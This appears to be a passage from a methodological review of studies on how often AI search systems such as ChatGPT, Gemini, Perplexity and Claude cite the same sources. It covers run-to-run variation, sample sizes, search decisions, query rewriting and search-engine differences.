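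**News sources across many conversations.** Yang's figures use a different measure, cosine similarity, and cover only news websites, which received 32,865 of 366,087 citations, or 9%. Reuters accounted for 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 1.5% of those from Perplexity's. The Associated Press accounted for 12.2% of OpenAI's, 2.0% of Google's and 0.9% of Perplexity's. Cosine similarity squares the counts, so the most-cited outlets weigh heavily in the result. Reuters alone contributes nearly two-thirds of the sum of squares for OpenAI. Google's and Perplexity's models spread their news citations more widely, which helps explain why they resembled each other more than either resembled OpenAI's.

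Each conversation in Search Arena involved only two models, so Yang did not compare all the providers on the same questions. The difference in questions probably doesn't explain much of the low scores, because models from the same provider also answered different sets of questions, and their similarity scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. The models date from early 2025, though, and newer ones may cite other sources most often.

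For each query, Grossman and colleagues collected sources from three Google products: the first page of ordinary search results, the AI Overview and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They kept only the queries for which all three returned sources. The lists averaged 8.75 sources for Google Search, 9.24 for AI Overviews and 9.68 for Gemini. These averages are close, so the penalty for unequal lists can explain little of the result.

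| Pair | Jaccard overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The two AI products' sources overlapped the least, even though both products come from Google and use Gemini models. The rank-biased scores are higher than the Jaccard scores, but this doesn't prove that the products agree more near the top of their lists. Rank-biased overlap averages the share of pages that two lists have in common, and for partly matching lists of equal length, that share is always higher than the Jaccard overlap.

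Low overlap between companies also occurs in ordinary search. On a sample of 100 queries, Grossman and colleagues measured a rank-biased overlap of 0.14 between Google's and Bing's results, lower than the overlap between Google Search and either of Google's AI products. Few people may have noticed this when most used only Google.

Chen and colleagues used 100 templates such as "Rank the best {topic} from 1 to 10" and filled each with ten consumer topics, including smartphones, hotels and credit cards. They compared the domains cited by each of four AI systems with those in Google's first ten results.

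| Model | Average overlap with Google | Median |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.1% | 8.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 15.2% | 14.3% |

The median is worth reporting alongside the average. GPT-4o cited none of the domains in Google's top ten on at least half of the questions, though its average of 4.0% might suggest a small but regular overlap.

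These percentages measure each AI system's overlap with Google, not the AI systems' overlap with one another. Two systems that each share 10% of their domains with Google could have identical lists or have no domains in common outside Google's list. On a smaller set of 216 questions, Chen and colleagues also compared the other models directly with Gemini and again found low overlap.

### Why the figures don't conflict

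The results range from less than 1% to more than 50%, but they measure different things.

Some of the widest gaps between overlap figures come from whether pages or domains are compared. In Tannenbaum's audit, domain overlap was more than three times URL overlap. *Synthetic Sources?* reports a larger difference, with overlap of 16% to 48% for domains and 1.3% to 3.8% for URLs, using the same calculation. Different providers therefore often cite the same websites but seldom the same pages on them. A domain match is weak evidence that two readers saw the same information, since two Reddit threads can give opposite advice. But domains are the more useful unit for a publisher who wants to know which systems cite its site.

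The rule for subdomains also changes the count of websites. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, found 23,399 hostnames but 21,033 domains among 131,514 citations in answers about companies from the Nordic and Baltic countries and their neighbours. Grouping subdomains can combine separate sites, as it did with rekvizitai.vz.lt and the business newspaper at vz.lt.

In the same data, 23,027 of Gemini's 23,032 citation addresses pointed to a Google redirect service instead of the publisher's own site. Żatuchin recovered the publisher's site from the title stored with each link. Without this step, Gemini would have appeared to cite almost nothing but a single Google website, which could have eliminated its measured overlap with every other system. Chen and Koudas had the same problem on a smaller scale. They followed the redirects that still worked, but could recover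 only the website for those that had expired.

Tannenbaum's URL overlap of 0.0079 may be too low because it counts only stored addresses that match exactly. Tannenbaum left the matching of equivalent addresses to future work, whereas Chen and Koudas removed tracking tags and other small differences between addresses. ChatGPT shared a few exact addresses with Copilot and Perplexity, so tags can't have hidden every match. The domain overlap of 0.0265 avoids most of this problem and is safer to quote.

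Pooling the questions also raises the figures. Tannenbaum's average URL overlap was 0.8% per pair of lists, but 19 of the 528 URLs in the whole audit, or 3.6%, appeared in more than one system. The same citations give a higher figure when pooled because a URL counts as shared if any of the three other systems cited it, on any of the 15 questions. The pooled figure is the one to compare with the 1.3% to 3.8% from *Synthetic Sources?*, and the two studies agree well despite their different topics.

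Overlap varies with the type of question and the device. In the study by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews and Google Search had an overlap of 0.24 on debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, but only 0.08 on short shopping queries. The rank-biased overlap between the same two products was 0.31 on desktop computers and 0.23 on phones.

To test whether sources overlap more for well-known subjects, Chen and colleagues asked 108 questions comparing famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and 108 comparing less familiar ones, such as the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex. For Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, the overlap with Google was 3 to 4 percentage points higher for the less familiar brands. For GPT-4o it was 1.9%, compared with 1.3% for the famous brands, a difference that could be chance. A likely reason for the higher overlap is that fewer websites discuss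 niche products, so the systems have fewer pages to choose from. This fits the idea that the systems disagree partly because many similar pages are available. But some specialised topics also have many pages, such as the product in Tannenbaum's questions, which marketers write about constantly.

Finally, every measure here compares addresses, not text. News agencies sell their stories to other publishers, so one system may cite an Associated Press report on the agency's own site while another cites a copy on Yahoo. URL and domain overlap would both be zero, although the links lead to the same article. Translations and mirrored pages cause the same error. Tannenbaum suggests grouping near-identical pages by content before counting, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from citing different copies of the same text.

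## Separating provider differences from run-to-run variation

ChatGPT would probably cite some different sources if asked the same question twice. An auditor who asks ChatGPT and Gemini a question once each therefore can't tell whether a difference in their sources comes from the providers or from run-to-run variation. The auditor needs to ask each system the question several times and check whether the sources differ more between the two systems than between runs of the same system.

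### How much one system varies

When Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT's website each of 80 questions 20 times, the candidate pages of two runs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.303 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.292 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The overlaps by hostname were higher, at 0.408 and 0.402, because ChatGPT often found different pages on the same sites. Over the 20 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant gathered an average of 132 distinct pages per question, and only 7.7% of its candidate pages appeared in 14 or more runs.

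Citations can vary even more than candidates between runs, because the model chooses which pages to cite each time. Chen and Koudas found an overlap of 0.15 between the pages that GPT-5.4 nano cited in two API runs on the same day.

Most of this variation appears between runs made close together. In July 2026, Mehri and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same 100 questions three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. The cited domains overlapped by 0.304 between runs on the same occasion and by 0.279 between runs on different days, so waiting a day or more made little difference. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) reports the same pattern for 32 German-language questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google AI Mode (Google's conversational search) from servers in Switzerland. Depending on the subject, the cited sources overlapped by 0.32 to 0.43 between runs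 less than 24 hours apart, and by 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days.

Ordinary search results also vary from run to run, but less than AI search results do. Grossman and colleagues repeated 100 queries and found that Google Search was more consistent than AI Overviews or Gemini.

It is less clear which AI search system is the most consistent. Sielinski sent three systems the same questions every day for nine days in February 2026, with 200 questions on each of three consumer topics. The table compares those results with those of two other studies.

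| Study | What it compared | OpenAI | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski | Domains, one to eight days apart (medians) | 0.33 to 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Sources, within 24 hours | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Tannenbaum | URLs, one day apart | 0.17 | Not tested | 0.55 |

Gemini is the least consistent system in the first row and the most consistent in the second. The studies used different questions, languages and ways of accessing the systems, and any of these could explain the difference. An auditor therefore has to measure the baseline with the same questions used to compare providers, rather than take it from another study.

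Tannenbaum compared provider differences with run-to-run variation on a small scale. The pages cited by the same system on 5 and 6 June 2026 had an average overlap of 0.330, about 42 times the average of 0.0079 between different systems on 6 June.

The 0.330 is uncertain. The data for 4 and 5 June were identical for every question and system, so the collection software may have reused old answers. Tannenbaum left out 4 June for this reason, but warns that a change in collection could also explain part of the shift from 5 to 6 June. If the software reused some answers on 6 June too, the 0.330 is too high. The figure also excludes Google, which had no data for 5 June. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain. Even with Chen and Koudas's 0.15 as the baseline, a system would resemble itself about 19 times as closely as it resembled another.

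The baseline also helps show whether the systems really have different preferences, which Tannenbaum's random-draw comparison left open. If ChatGPT had picked 18 pages at random from 900 suitable ones each day, its two lists would have overlapped by about 0.01. They overlapped by 0.17, so ChatGPT was returning to pages that the other systems rarely cited.

### The penalty for switching systems

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) is a much larger study designed around this comparison. Between 11 and 14 July 2026, the researchers sent 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity without logging in. Each system received each prompt 50 times with the location set to Germany and 50 times with it set to the United States, for a total of 60,000 responses. The researchers took 150 prompts from two public collections and wrote the other 50. Every prompt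 was one that a system would plausibly answer with a list, such as a request for five robot vacuum cleaners that suit a flat with pets.

The study compared the items in the answers, such as vacuum cleaners, not the pages the answers cited. Its figures therefore measure how much the systems' answers differ, and quoting them as differences in sources would be misleading.

A language model extracted the items from each response in order. Two people checked 180 of these lists and found no wrong first items and very few other errors. The researchers scored pairs of lists by rank-biased overlap, with heavy weight on the top few items. Pairs of answers from the same system to the same prompt averaged 0.73 for ChatGPT, 0.68 for Gemini and 0.67 for Perplexity, and the first item differed in 32% of pairs. A batch of 50 runs usually took less than ten minutes, so changes on the web can hardly explain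 these differences.

To find what switching systems adds, the study subtracts the similarity between two systems from their average similarity to themselves:

P_AB = (s_AA + s_BB) / 2 − s_AB

Here s_AA is the average similarity between two runs of system A, s_BB is the same for system B, and s_AB is the average similarity between a run of A and a run of B. Suppose s_AA is 0.73, s_BB is 0.68, and s_AB is 0.525. The penalty is then (0.73 + 0.68) / 2 − 0.525 = 0.18. If it were zero, switching from A to B would change the answer no more, on average, than asking the same system again.

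| Pair | Within each system | Between the two | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.701 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| ChatGPT and Perplexity | 0.699 | 0.501 | 0.198 |
| Gemini and Perplexity | 0.674 | 0.467 | 0.208 |
| Average | 0.691 | 0.507 | 0.184 |

The penalty was above zero in 94% of the 1,200 comparisons, so the difference between systems is real and widespread. Its size is uneven, and the median penalty of 0.139 is well below the average.

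The penalty was largest for open-ended prompts, at 0.230 for the most open-ended quarter of comparisons and 0.095 for the quarter with the most settled answers. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers judged how open-ended a prompt was by the consistency of the third system, which was not part of the comparison. Audits of product recommendations will therefore tend to show larger differences between providers than audits of factual questions, even with the same systems.

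Changing the country had a much smaller effect. The same calculation, with Germany and the United States in place of two systems, gave penalties of 0.028 for ChatGPT, 0.039 for Gemini and 0.006 for Perplexity. But for about one prompt in six, the country penalty was above 0.10 on at least one system.

Sometimes the systems disagree completely and consistently. One prompt asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned it and listed the same three other sports in all 100 of its answers, so someone who used only Perplexity could repeat the question many times without discovering the difference. In the study, 14 prompts had an item that one system almost always listed first and another never listed.

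The formula also works for source lists. In Tannenbaum's audit, the pages ChatGPT cited overlapped by 0.17 from one day to the next and Perplexity's by 0.55, for an average of 0.36. The two systems overlapped with each other by only 0.0055, so switching between them removed almost all of the agreement, a penalty of about 0.35. For the listed answers in *Ask Again*, the penalty by Jaccard overlap was 0.174, less than a third of the average overlap of 0.60 within systems. Sources may therefore differ between providers far more than answers do, although Tannenbaum's 15 questions about marketing software are weak evidence for the comparison. A penalty can't be larger than the average similarity within the two systems, so it is best to report both numbers.

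Other evidence also suggests that sources and answers vary somewhat independently. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the visible sources across runs of the same prompt. Runs that shared more domains had only slightly more similar answers (correlations of 0.06 to 0.11). *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers read alike.

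### Uncertainty in citation shares

Many audits report each website's citation share, its percentage of all the citations a system gave, instead of comparing lists of sources question by question. These shares are also estimates from a sample, although they look more reliable than a single list because they pool hundreds of answers.

In one example from Sielinski, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of the citations in OpenAI's answers to 200 questions about running gear, and Runner's World received 6.0%. To measure the uncertainty, Sielinski randomly resampled the collected answers 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shares each time. The middle 95% of the results, which form a confidence interval, ran from about 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and from 4% to 8% for Runner's World. The intervals overlap, so Sielinski argues that this sample can't establish which site the system cites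 more.

Sielinski later sent the running-gear questions 25 times at ten-minute intervals, which was enough to identify Tom's Guide as the most-cited site in OpenAI's system, with a share between about 9.4% and 12.5%. The first sample had ranked the sites in the right order but was too small to confirm it.

An interval calculated from one day's answers can also be badly wrong, because it doesn't account for changes between days. On the first day of the nine-day collection, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%. On the other eight days, its share was close to zero.

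Asking more questions on the first day would have made the mistaken result look more certain. Mehri and colleagues tested this in a simulation where each day had its own random shift that affected every question. Intervals that ignored the shift should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 76% of the time with 25 questions and 16% with 1,600, because the extra questions narrowed the interval without correcting the shift. To generalise beyond one day, an auditor has to collect data on several days.

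### Changes over weeks

A page that disappears from a system's citations may have dropped out of the set of pages the system uses, or it may have gone uncited in that run by chance. Mehri and colleagues prove that, under their model, an auditor who asks only once a day cannot tell which happened, no matter how many days the audit lasts.

Suppose a page is always available to system A, which cites it in 60% of runs. The page is available to system B on a random 80% of days, and B cites it in 75% of runs on those days. With one run a day, both systems cite the page 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60), with the same random variation from day to day. Running each system twice a day shows the difference. When the first run cites the page, the second also cites it 60% of the time for A and 75% for B.

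In a collection of Google AI Overviews from July 2026, 46% of the domains present in one round were missing from the next. Mehri and colleagues estimate that only 4.5% had really left the set Google was using, though the estimate depends on a statistical model they have not finished checking.

Over longer periods, real change becomes much larger. The drift that Chen and Koudas found in GPT-5.4 nano's citations was slower in those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. For Gemini, the variation that two fortnights shared fell from 47% after two weeks to 29% after ten, compared with 14% after ten weeks for GPT-5.4 nano. Pages that did well on their own sites in June were therefore a weak guide to September, particularly for OpenAI's model. (The figure for Perplexity fell to zero, but the study recorded so few citations for Perplexity that this means little.)

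A common stability check, which compares each page's citation counts on odd and even days, would have missed this change. If a page received many citations in July and none in September, about half of the July citations would fall on odd dates and half on even ones, so its two totals would still be similar. Chen and Koudas found a correlation of 0.82 between the two counts, which looks very stable despite the drift.

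Some of the change over weeks would happen without AI, because ordinary search results change too. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports an audit by Kirsten and colleagues in which the pages cited by AI Overviews overlapped by 18% after two months, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

### How many runs are enough

Schulte and colleagues give the most specific advice, recommending at least seven runs per question for tracking brands and eight for tracking sources. These numbers are probably too low. The researchers ran each question ten times, drew smaller samples from those ten runs, and measured how far each sample's result was from the result for all ten. A sample of eight contains most of the ten runs, so its result is bound to be close to the full result, a limitation the paper acknowledges. For brands, they report a standard error (the typical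 size of the random error) of 0.08 with seven runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error calculated from their single-run figure would be about 0.15, and it would take about 16 runs to get below 0.10.

No single number suits every claim, however. The table gives rough minimums, some from the studies and some from standard formulas.

| Claim | Minimum for each system |
|---|---|
| Two systems overlap less than each does with itself, on average | 2 runs per question, over many questions |
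| One system cites a page far more often (80% of runs against 20%) | About 7 runs |
| One system cites a page somewhat more often (50% against 30%) | About 90 runs |
| A system cites a page in fewer than 15% of runs | 20 runs without a citation |
| A system usually lists a certain item first | 8 runs if it leads clearly, more than 25 if the race is close |
| A website's citation share, to within an interval 5 points wide | 40 to 50 questions for Gemini, 100 for Perplexity, at least 150 for OpenAI |
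| A system's sources have changed over time | 2 runs per question on each of several dates |

The figures of 7 and 90 assume a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time. They differ so much because halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues report that eight runs were almost always enough to identify the item that most often came first when it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs were enough about half the time, and 25 runs only 60% of the time. When the lead is that small, reporting how often each item came first is more informative than naming only the most frequent one.

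For claims about providers in general, extra questions usually help more than extra runs. Running one question fifty times gives a precise result for that question but little evidence about others. In *Ask Again*, differences between prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in consistency, while topic, system and country together accounted for less than 5%.

An auditor can also use the answers collected so far to decide when to stop. *From Stochastic to Stable* (Sielinski, 2026) proposes collecting answers until the ranking of websites has settled and the differences between their shares are larger than the uncertainty in those shares. An auditor who waited only for a narrow interval could stop too early, because Sielinski found that intervals for OpenAI's system sometimes narrowed and then widened again as more answers came in.

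Comparing two systems on too few runs can suggest a difference that doesn't exist or miss one that does. If both systems cite a page in half of their runs, a single run of each will find exactly one citing it 50% of the time, and the auditor will report a false difference. If one system cites the page in 90% of runs and the other in 30%, a single run of each will show no difference 34% of the time, because both cite it (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27) or neither does (0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07).

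Claims that only one system cites a page are especially weak. If a system doesn't cite a page in three runs, its true rate of citing that page could still be as high as 63%, by the usual 95% standard. After only one run, it could be as high as 95%. Tannenbaum's audit found 509 pages that only one system cited, which is good evidence that overlap is low on average, but the other systems might have cited any particular one of those pages on a second try.

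## Tracing differences to the decision to search and the wording of queries

If ChatGPT and Claude cite different pages for the same question across repeated runs, the cause may lie in the first two stages, before either system retrieves anything. One may have answered from memory while the other searched, or both may have searched with different queries. The finished answer often doesn't show which happened, so an auditor needs a trace, a record of the steps between the question and the answer.

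Researchers have obtained traces in three ways. In one, Amani and colleagues asked users to request their chat histories and donate them, since European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. These files record everyday use of the real products, often including the queries and search results. But users ask different questions, so donated chats can't show how two systems would handle the same one.

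An auditor can make that comparison through an API, using a program to send every model the same questions and save a record of each search. OpenAI says its records usually include the queries. The auditor has to avoid models that search before every response, because they don't decide whether to search.

The last kind of trace is the data a website streams to the browser while it writes an answer. Jiang and colleagues used this data to study ChatGPT, but it is also incomplete. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the queries were visible in only 1,339 of 1,600 runs.

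### How often each model searches

A September 2026 study by Amani and colleagues combines donated chats with API tests. It covers 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The researchers also sent 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT conversations to one model from each provider through its API. They used only the first messages of conversations and excluded prompts with personal information. ChatGPT had originally used search for 500 of the prompts and answered the other 500 without it.

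| Provider | Users | Donated conversations | Replies that used search | Model tested by API | Searches on the 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 310 | 143,730 | 6.1% | GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| DeepSeek | 101 | 9,262 | 4.8% | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |
| xAI | 100 | 9,005 | 5.6% | Grok-4.3 | 766 |
| Anthropic | 102 | 9,267 | 2.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |

Claude searched least often in the donated conversations and most often in the API test. The donated figures depend on what people asked and when, as well as on how the systems behave. Questions about travel, weather and shopping led to searches far more often than those about programming or mathematics, and all four products searched more over time. The API test is the fairer comparison because every model received the same prompts. However, the researchers chose half of those prompts because they had led to a search, so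 the test's rates are not estimates of everyday use.

GPT-5.3-chat also searched much less than ChatGPT had. Of the 500 prompts that had originally led to a search, it must have answered at least 360 without searching. The API may not be the only reason, because the donated conversations came from various ChatGPT models and some users may have turned search on manually.

GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 prompts, and the published totals and averages imply that all three other models also searched on about 129 of them (92%). If each model had picked its prompts at random, all four would have searched on only about 52 of the same prompts. GPT-5.3-chat therefore seems to have had a higher threshold for searching, rather than different criteria for which questions need it.

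Differences this large mean that two providers' sources can overlap only a little on average. GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both searched on at most 140 prompts, while at least one of them searched on 825 or more. Suppose that answers without a search cite nothing, and that a prompt scores 0 if only one model searched. The average Jaccard overlap across prompts where at least one model searched could then be no higher than 140/825, or 0.17, even if the two models cited the same pages whenever both searched. An auditor can remove this effect by comparing only the questions on which both systems searched.

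### The model or its instructions

A model may search often because of its training or because of instructions in its system prompt. Amani and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in three OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-chat and the older GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. Others had already extracted and published the models' system prompts. The o4-mini prompt includes the instruction "Err on the side of over-browsing". The GPT-5.3-chat prompt is more detailed and also lists cases that don't call for a search, such as greetings and requests to translate text the user has supplied.

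The researchers copied the passages about web search, put them into a common format, and gave each model the other models' instructions along with the same 1,000 prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to a search.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's | With o4-mini's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

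Instructions affect how often a model searches, but among these models most of the difference comes from the model itself. With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634, while GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 140 with the same instructions. Changing the instructions never changed a model's total by more than 162 prompts, but o4-mini searched on at least 338 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat whenever the two shared instructions.

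The experiment didn't include Claude, Grok or DeepSeek, so the balance could differ between providers. The study doesn't report repeats of the same setup, so a gap as small as 140 against 145 could be due to chance. Still, the o4-mini result means a provider can change how often its product searches by editing a few paragraphs of instructions. An auditor might then see the citations change even though the model's name stayed the same.

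### Whether searching improved the answers

To find out whether the searches were useful, the researchers reran the prompts on which each model had searched, this time with search turned off. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored both sets of answers from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the average score without search, then with it.

| Model | Factuality | Completeness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
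| GPT-5.3-chat | 2.81 → 3.50 | 2.56 → 3.52 | 3.26 → 4.06 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 2.50 → 3.13 | 2.91 → 3.50 | 3.48 → 3.74 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.30 → 3.81 | 3.57 → 4.13 | 4.18 → 4.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.41 → 3.29 | 3.30 → 3.47 | 3.85 → 3.72 |

Searching made three models' answers more factual and more complete. It made Claude's slightly more complete but slightly less factual and less relevant, probably because Claude searched on 825 prompts, including many it could already answer well, whereas GPT-5.3-chat searched only on prompts where searching could improve its answers more.

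The scores are rough, though. Three people rated 30 of the answers, and the judge's factuality score was within one point of their median only 67% of the time, which is weak agreement on a five-point scale. The judge's prompt contained only the question and the answer, so it may also have marked down recent facts that weren't in its training data. Claude's 0.12 drop in factuality is too small to rely on with such a judge, but the other models' gains of 0.5 or more are harder to dismiss.

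All four models scored higher on the prompts they had answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that the models are good at recognizing when they don't need to search. That is plausible, but those prompts may have been easier, and the study didn't test whether forcing a search would improve the answers.

### How many queries, and in what order

AI systems that search can send several queries at once or read the results of one query before writing the next. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT and Grok often sent queries in parallel, while Claude sent one at a time. The average numbers of queries for prompts that led to a search were as follows:

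| Provider | Product, donated conversations | Model, by API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.07 | 2.11 |
| Anthropic | 1.80 | 2.42 |
| xAI | 4.55 | 3.80 |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 | 2.84 |

The first DeepSeek figure may be unreliable because, according to the paper's appendix, DeepSeek's exported chats leave out the queries. Through the API, only GPT-5.3-chat sent queries in parallel, while Grok sent them one at a time. The search strategy therefore depends on both the model and how the provider sets up the product.

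The order of queries matters because only a follow-up query can draw on earlier results, as ChatGPT's second CCR8 query may have done. Two systems might begin with the same query, get different pages from their search engines, and then write different follow-ups. In that case, the different pages caused the different wording, rather than the reverse.

Versions of ChatGPT differ from one another in how they search more than the providers do. In the traces from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking averaged 11.82 queries per run, while GPT-5.3 Instant averaged 1.06. The two models were given different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in an average of 3.20 rounds and sent more than one query in 99.4% of its runs, compared with 6.2% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 31.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant.

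GPT-5.4 Thinking searched in several rounds in 87.6% of runs on questions that required combining information, but in only 10.8% of runs on factual lookups. Its queries also became narrower after the first round, with the share containing "site:", a command that limits a search to one website, rising from 25.1% to 54.7%. Such a query fixes the source before the search engine ranks any pages. Comparing GPT-5.4 Thinking with a fast version of Gemini would therefore measure the effect of the mode as well as the provider.

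### Where the words in a query come from

A search query is usually much shorter than the user's prompt. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Each model therefore has to leave out some of the prompt, and two models can leave out different parts.

They also add words, many from earlier in the conversation. Amani and colleagues traced about 80% of the terms in first queries to the conversation history and about 30% to the latest message, with some terms appearing in both. Later queries took more from search results, especially on Grok.

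An audit that sends single questions in new sessions will miss details that users give earlier in a conversation. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from a public research collection. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the others, the user's last message left out at least one kind of detail given earlier, such as a budget or a location. Someone who has mentioned a $900 limit and a need for Linux may end by asking only "Which is better?" The study didn't test how much the earlier messages change the answers.

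Other words in the queries come from the model's prior knowledge. When Chen and Koudas replayed their questions about home internet, GPT-5.4 nano wrote roughly four keyword-style queries per question. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user hadn't named to 28%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote roughly three full sub-questions that stayed closer to the user's wording. It added a year to 2% of them and a brand to 5%.

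The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 nano, with search turned off, which brands it would recommend for each question. When a brand was among those recommendations, the model included it in its search queries in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for other brands. On questions about business software for architects and builders, a market the model had much less information about, only 3% of its queries contained a brand the user hadn't named. The model can thus search for a well-known company by name before seeing any results, but a small company has to appear in the results first.

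Models may also search in a different language from the question's. In Jiang and colleagues' traces, GPT-5.3 Instant searched only in English in 67.0% of runs on Chinese questions, and GPT-5.5 Instant did so in 69.6%. The older GPT-5.2 Instant searched in both languages in 96.8% of its runs, though those runs covered fewer questions. English queries tend to find English pages, so a system that searches in Chinese will probably cite different sources for the same Chinese question than one that searches only in English.

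Current models can search in languages other than English. *CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 200 puzzles whose clues could not all be found in any one language. Only 5.8% of the errors came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. More often, a model switched to the wrong language or searched in only some of the languages it needed.

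### One question, two queries

Rewriting a user's question into a search query can change which sources a system cites, even when everything else is equal. In an invented example, a user asks two systems, "What's the best router for a large house?" System A searches for "best mesh router large house 2026 eero", adding a year and a brand. System B searches for "what kind of router covers a large house". Both use the same search engine, which returns three pages for each query, and both cite every page they receive.

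| Page | Returned for A | Returned for B |
|---|---|---|
| Eero's own page about routers for large homes | Yes | No |
| A 2026 review comparing Eero with a rival in a big house | Yes | No |
| A magazine's list of the best routers of 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| A 2023 guide to getting Wi-Fi in every room | No | Yes |
| A forum thread about routers for old houses | No | Yes |

The systems share one of the five cited pages, a Jaccard overlap of 0.2. Their answers may differ too, since two of A's three sources discuss Eero in detail, while B's are mostly about the general problem. Neither model rejected a page, although the citations alone might suggest that A's model prefers manufacturers' websites and B's prefers forums.

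### How much this can explain

There is some evidence that query rewriting affects citations. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that Gemini more often cited those whose titles closely matched one of the users' questions. A match one standard deviation closer was associated with 16.8% more citations. For GPT-5.4 nano the difference was close to zero (−0.2%), which Chen and Koudas attribute to its heavier rewriting. A page titled with the user's exact question has less of an advantage if the model searches for different words.

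Different queries don't always lead to different pages. GPT-5.4 nano's queries for the same question overlapped by only 2.7% between two runs on the same day, while the pages it cited overlapped by 15%. Much of the rewording is also random, so it makes one system vary between runs without consistently distinguishing it from other providers' systems. Lasting differences between providers have to come from query patterns that persist across runs, such as adding brands or searching in English.

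Tannenbaum's audit compared systems only when both had cited something, so the decision to search can't explain the very low overlap it found. Different queries could have contributed.

None of these studies reports a direct test, which would involve sending the queries from two systems to one search engine and counting the pages the results had in common. Zeng and colleagues came close by giving all ten models the same tools and Google Search. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 69.7% of the puzzles on average, and the weakest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, solved 33.8%. But the study measured correct answers rather than shared pages, and the gap reflects how well each model reasoned about what it found as well as how well it searched.

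Chen and Koudas did the reverse, sending GPT-5.4 nano's queries to Google and Bing. Less than 1% of the pages the model had retrieved appeared in either engine's top ten results, so two systems could write identical queries and still receive almost entirely different pages.

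## Tracing differences to the index, its ranking and publishers' access rules

When two AI search systems send the same query but receive different pages, their search engines may index different pages, rank the same pages differently, or return different numbers of results. A publisher may also allow one provider to use its pages and refuse another.

List length alone can make two systems look different. If one engine returned the first 5 pages of a ranking and another returned the first 14 of the same ranking, the Jaccard overlap between the two lists would be only 0.36.

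Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, tested the effect of changing only the search engine. On one day in May 2026, they gave 100 difficult questions to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which decided when to search and which pages to open. The agent answered every question once with each of three commercial search services. The model, its instructions and the software for opening pages stayed the same.

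| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions where the first search returned text supporting the right answer | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Share of supporting results that were in first place | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| Questions on which the agent opened a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The totals are nearly equal, but the agent got different questions right with different services. It answered 44 of the 100 questions correctly with at least one service. Brave's first results supported the right answer more than twice as often as Firecrawl's, perhaps partly because Brave supplied about three times as much text. The agent tried each question only once with each service, so some of the gap between 26 and 44 would probably also appear if it used one service three times.

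### The pages each search returns

In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, the length of the result lists varied widely between products.

| Product | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| Grok | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 14.4 |

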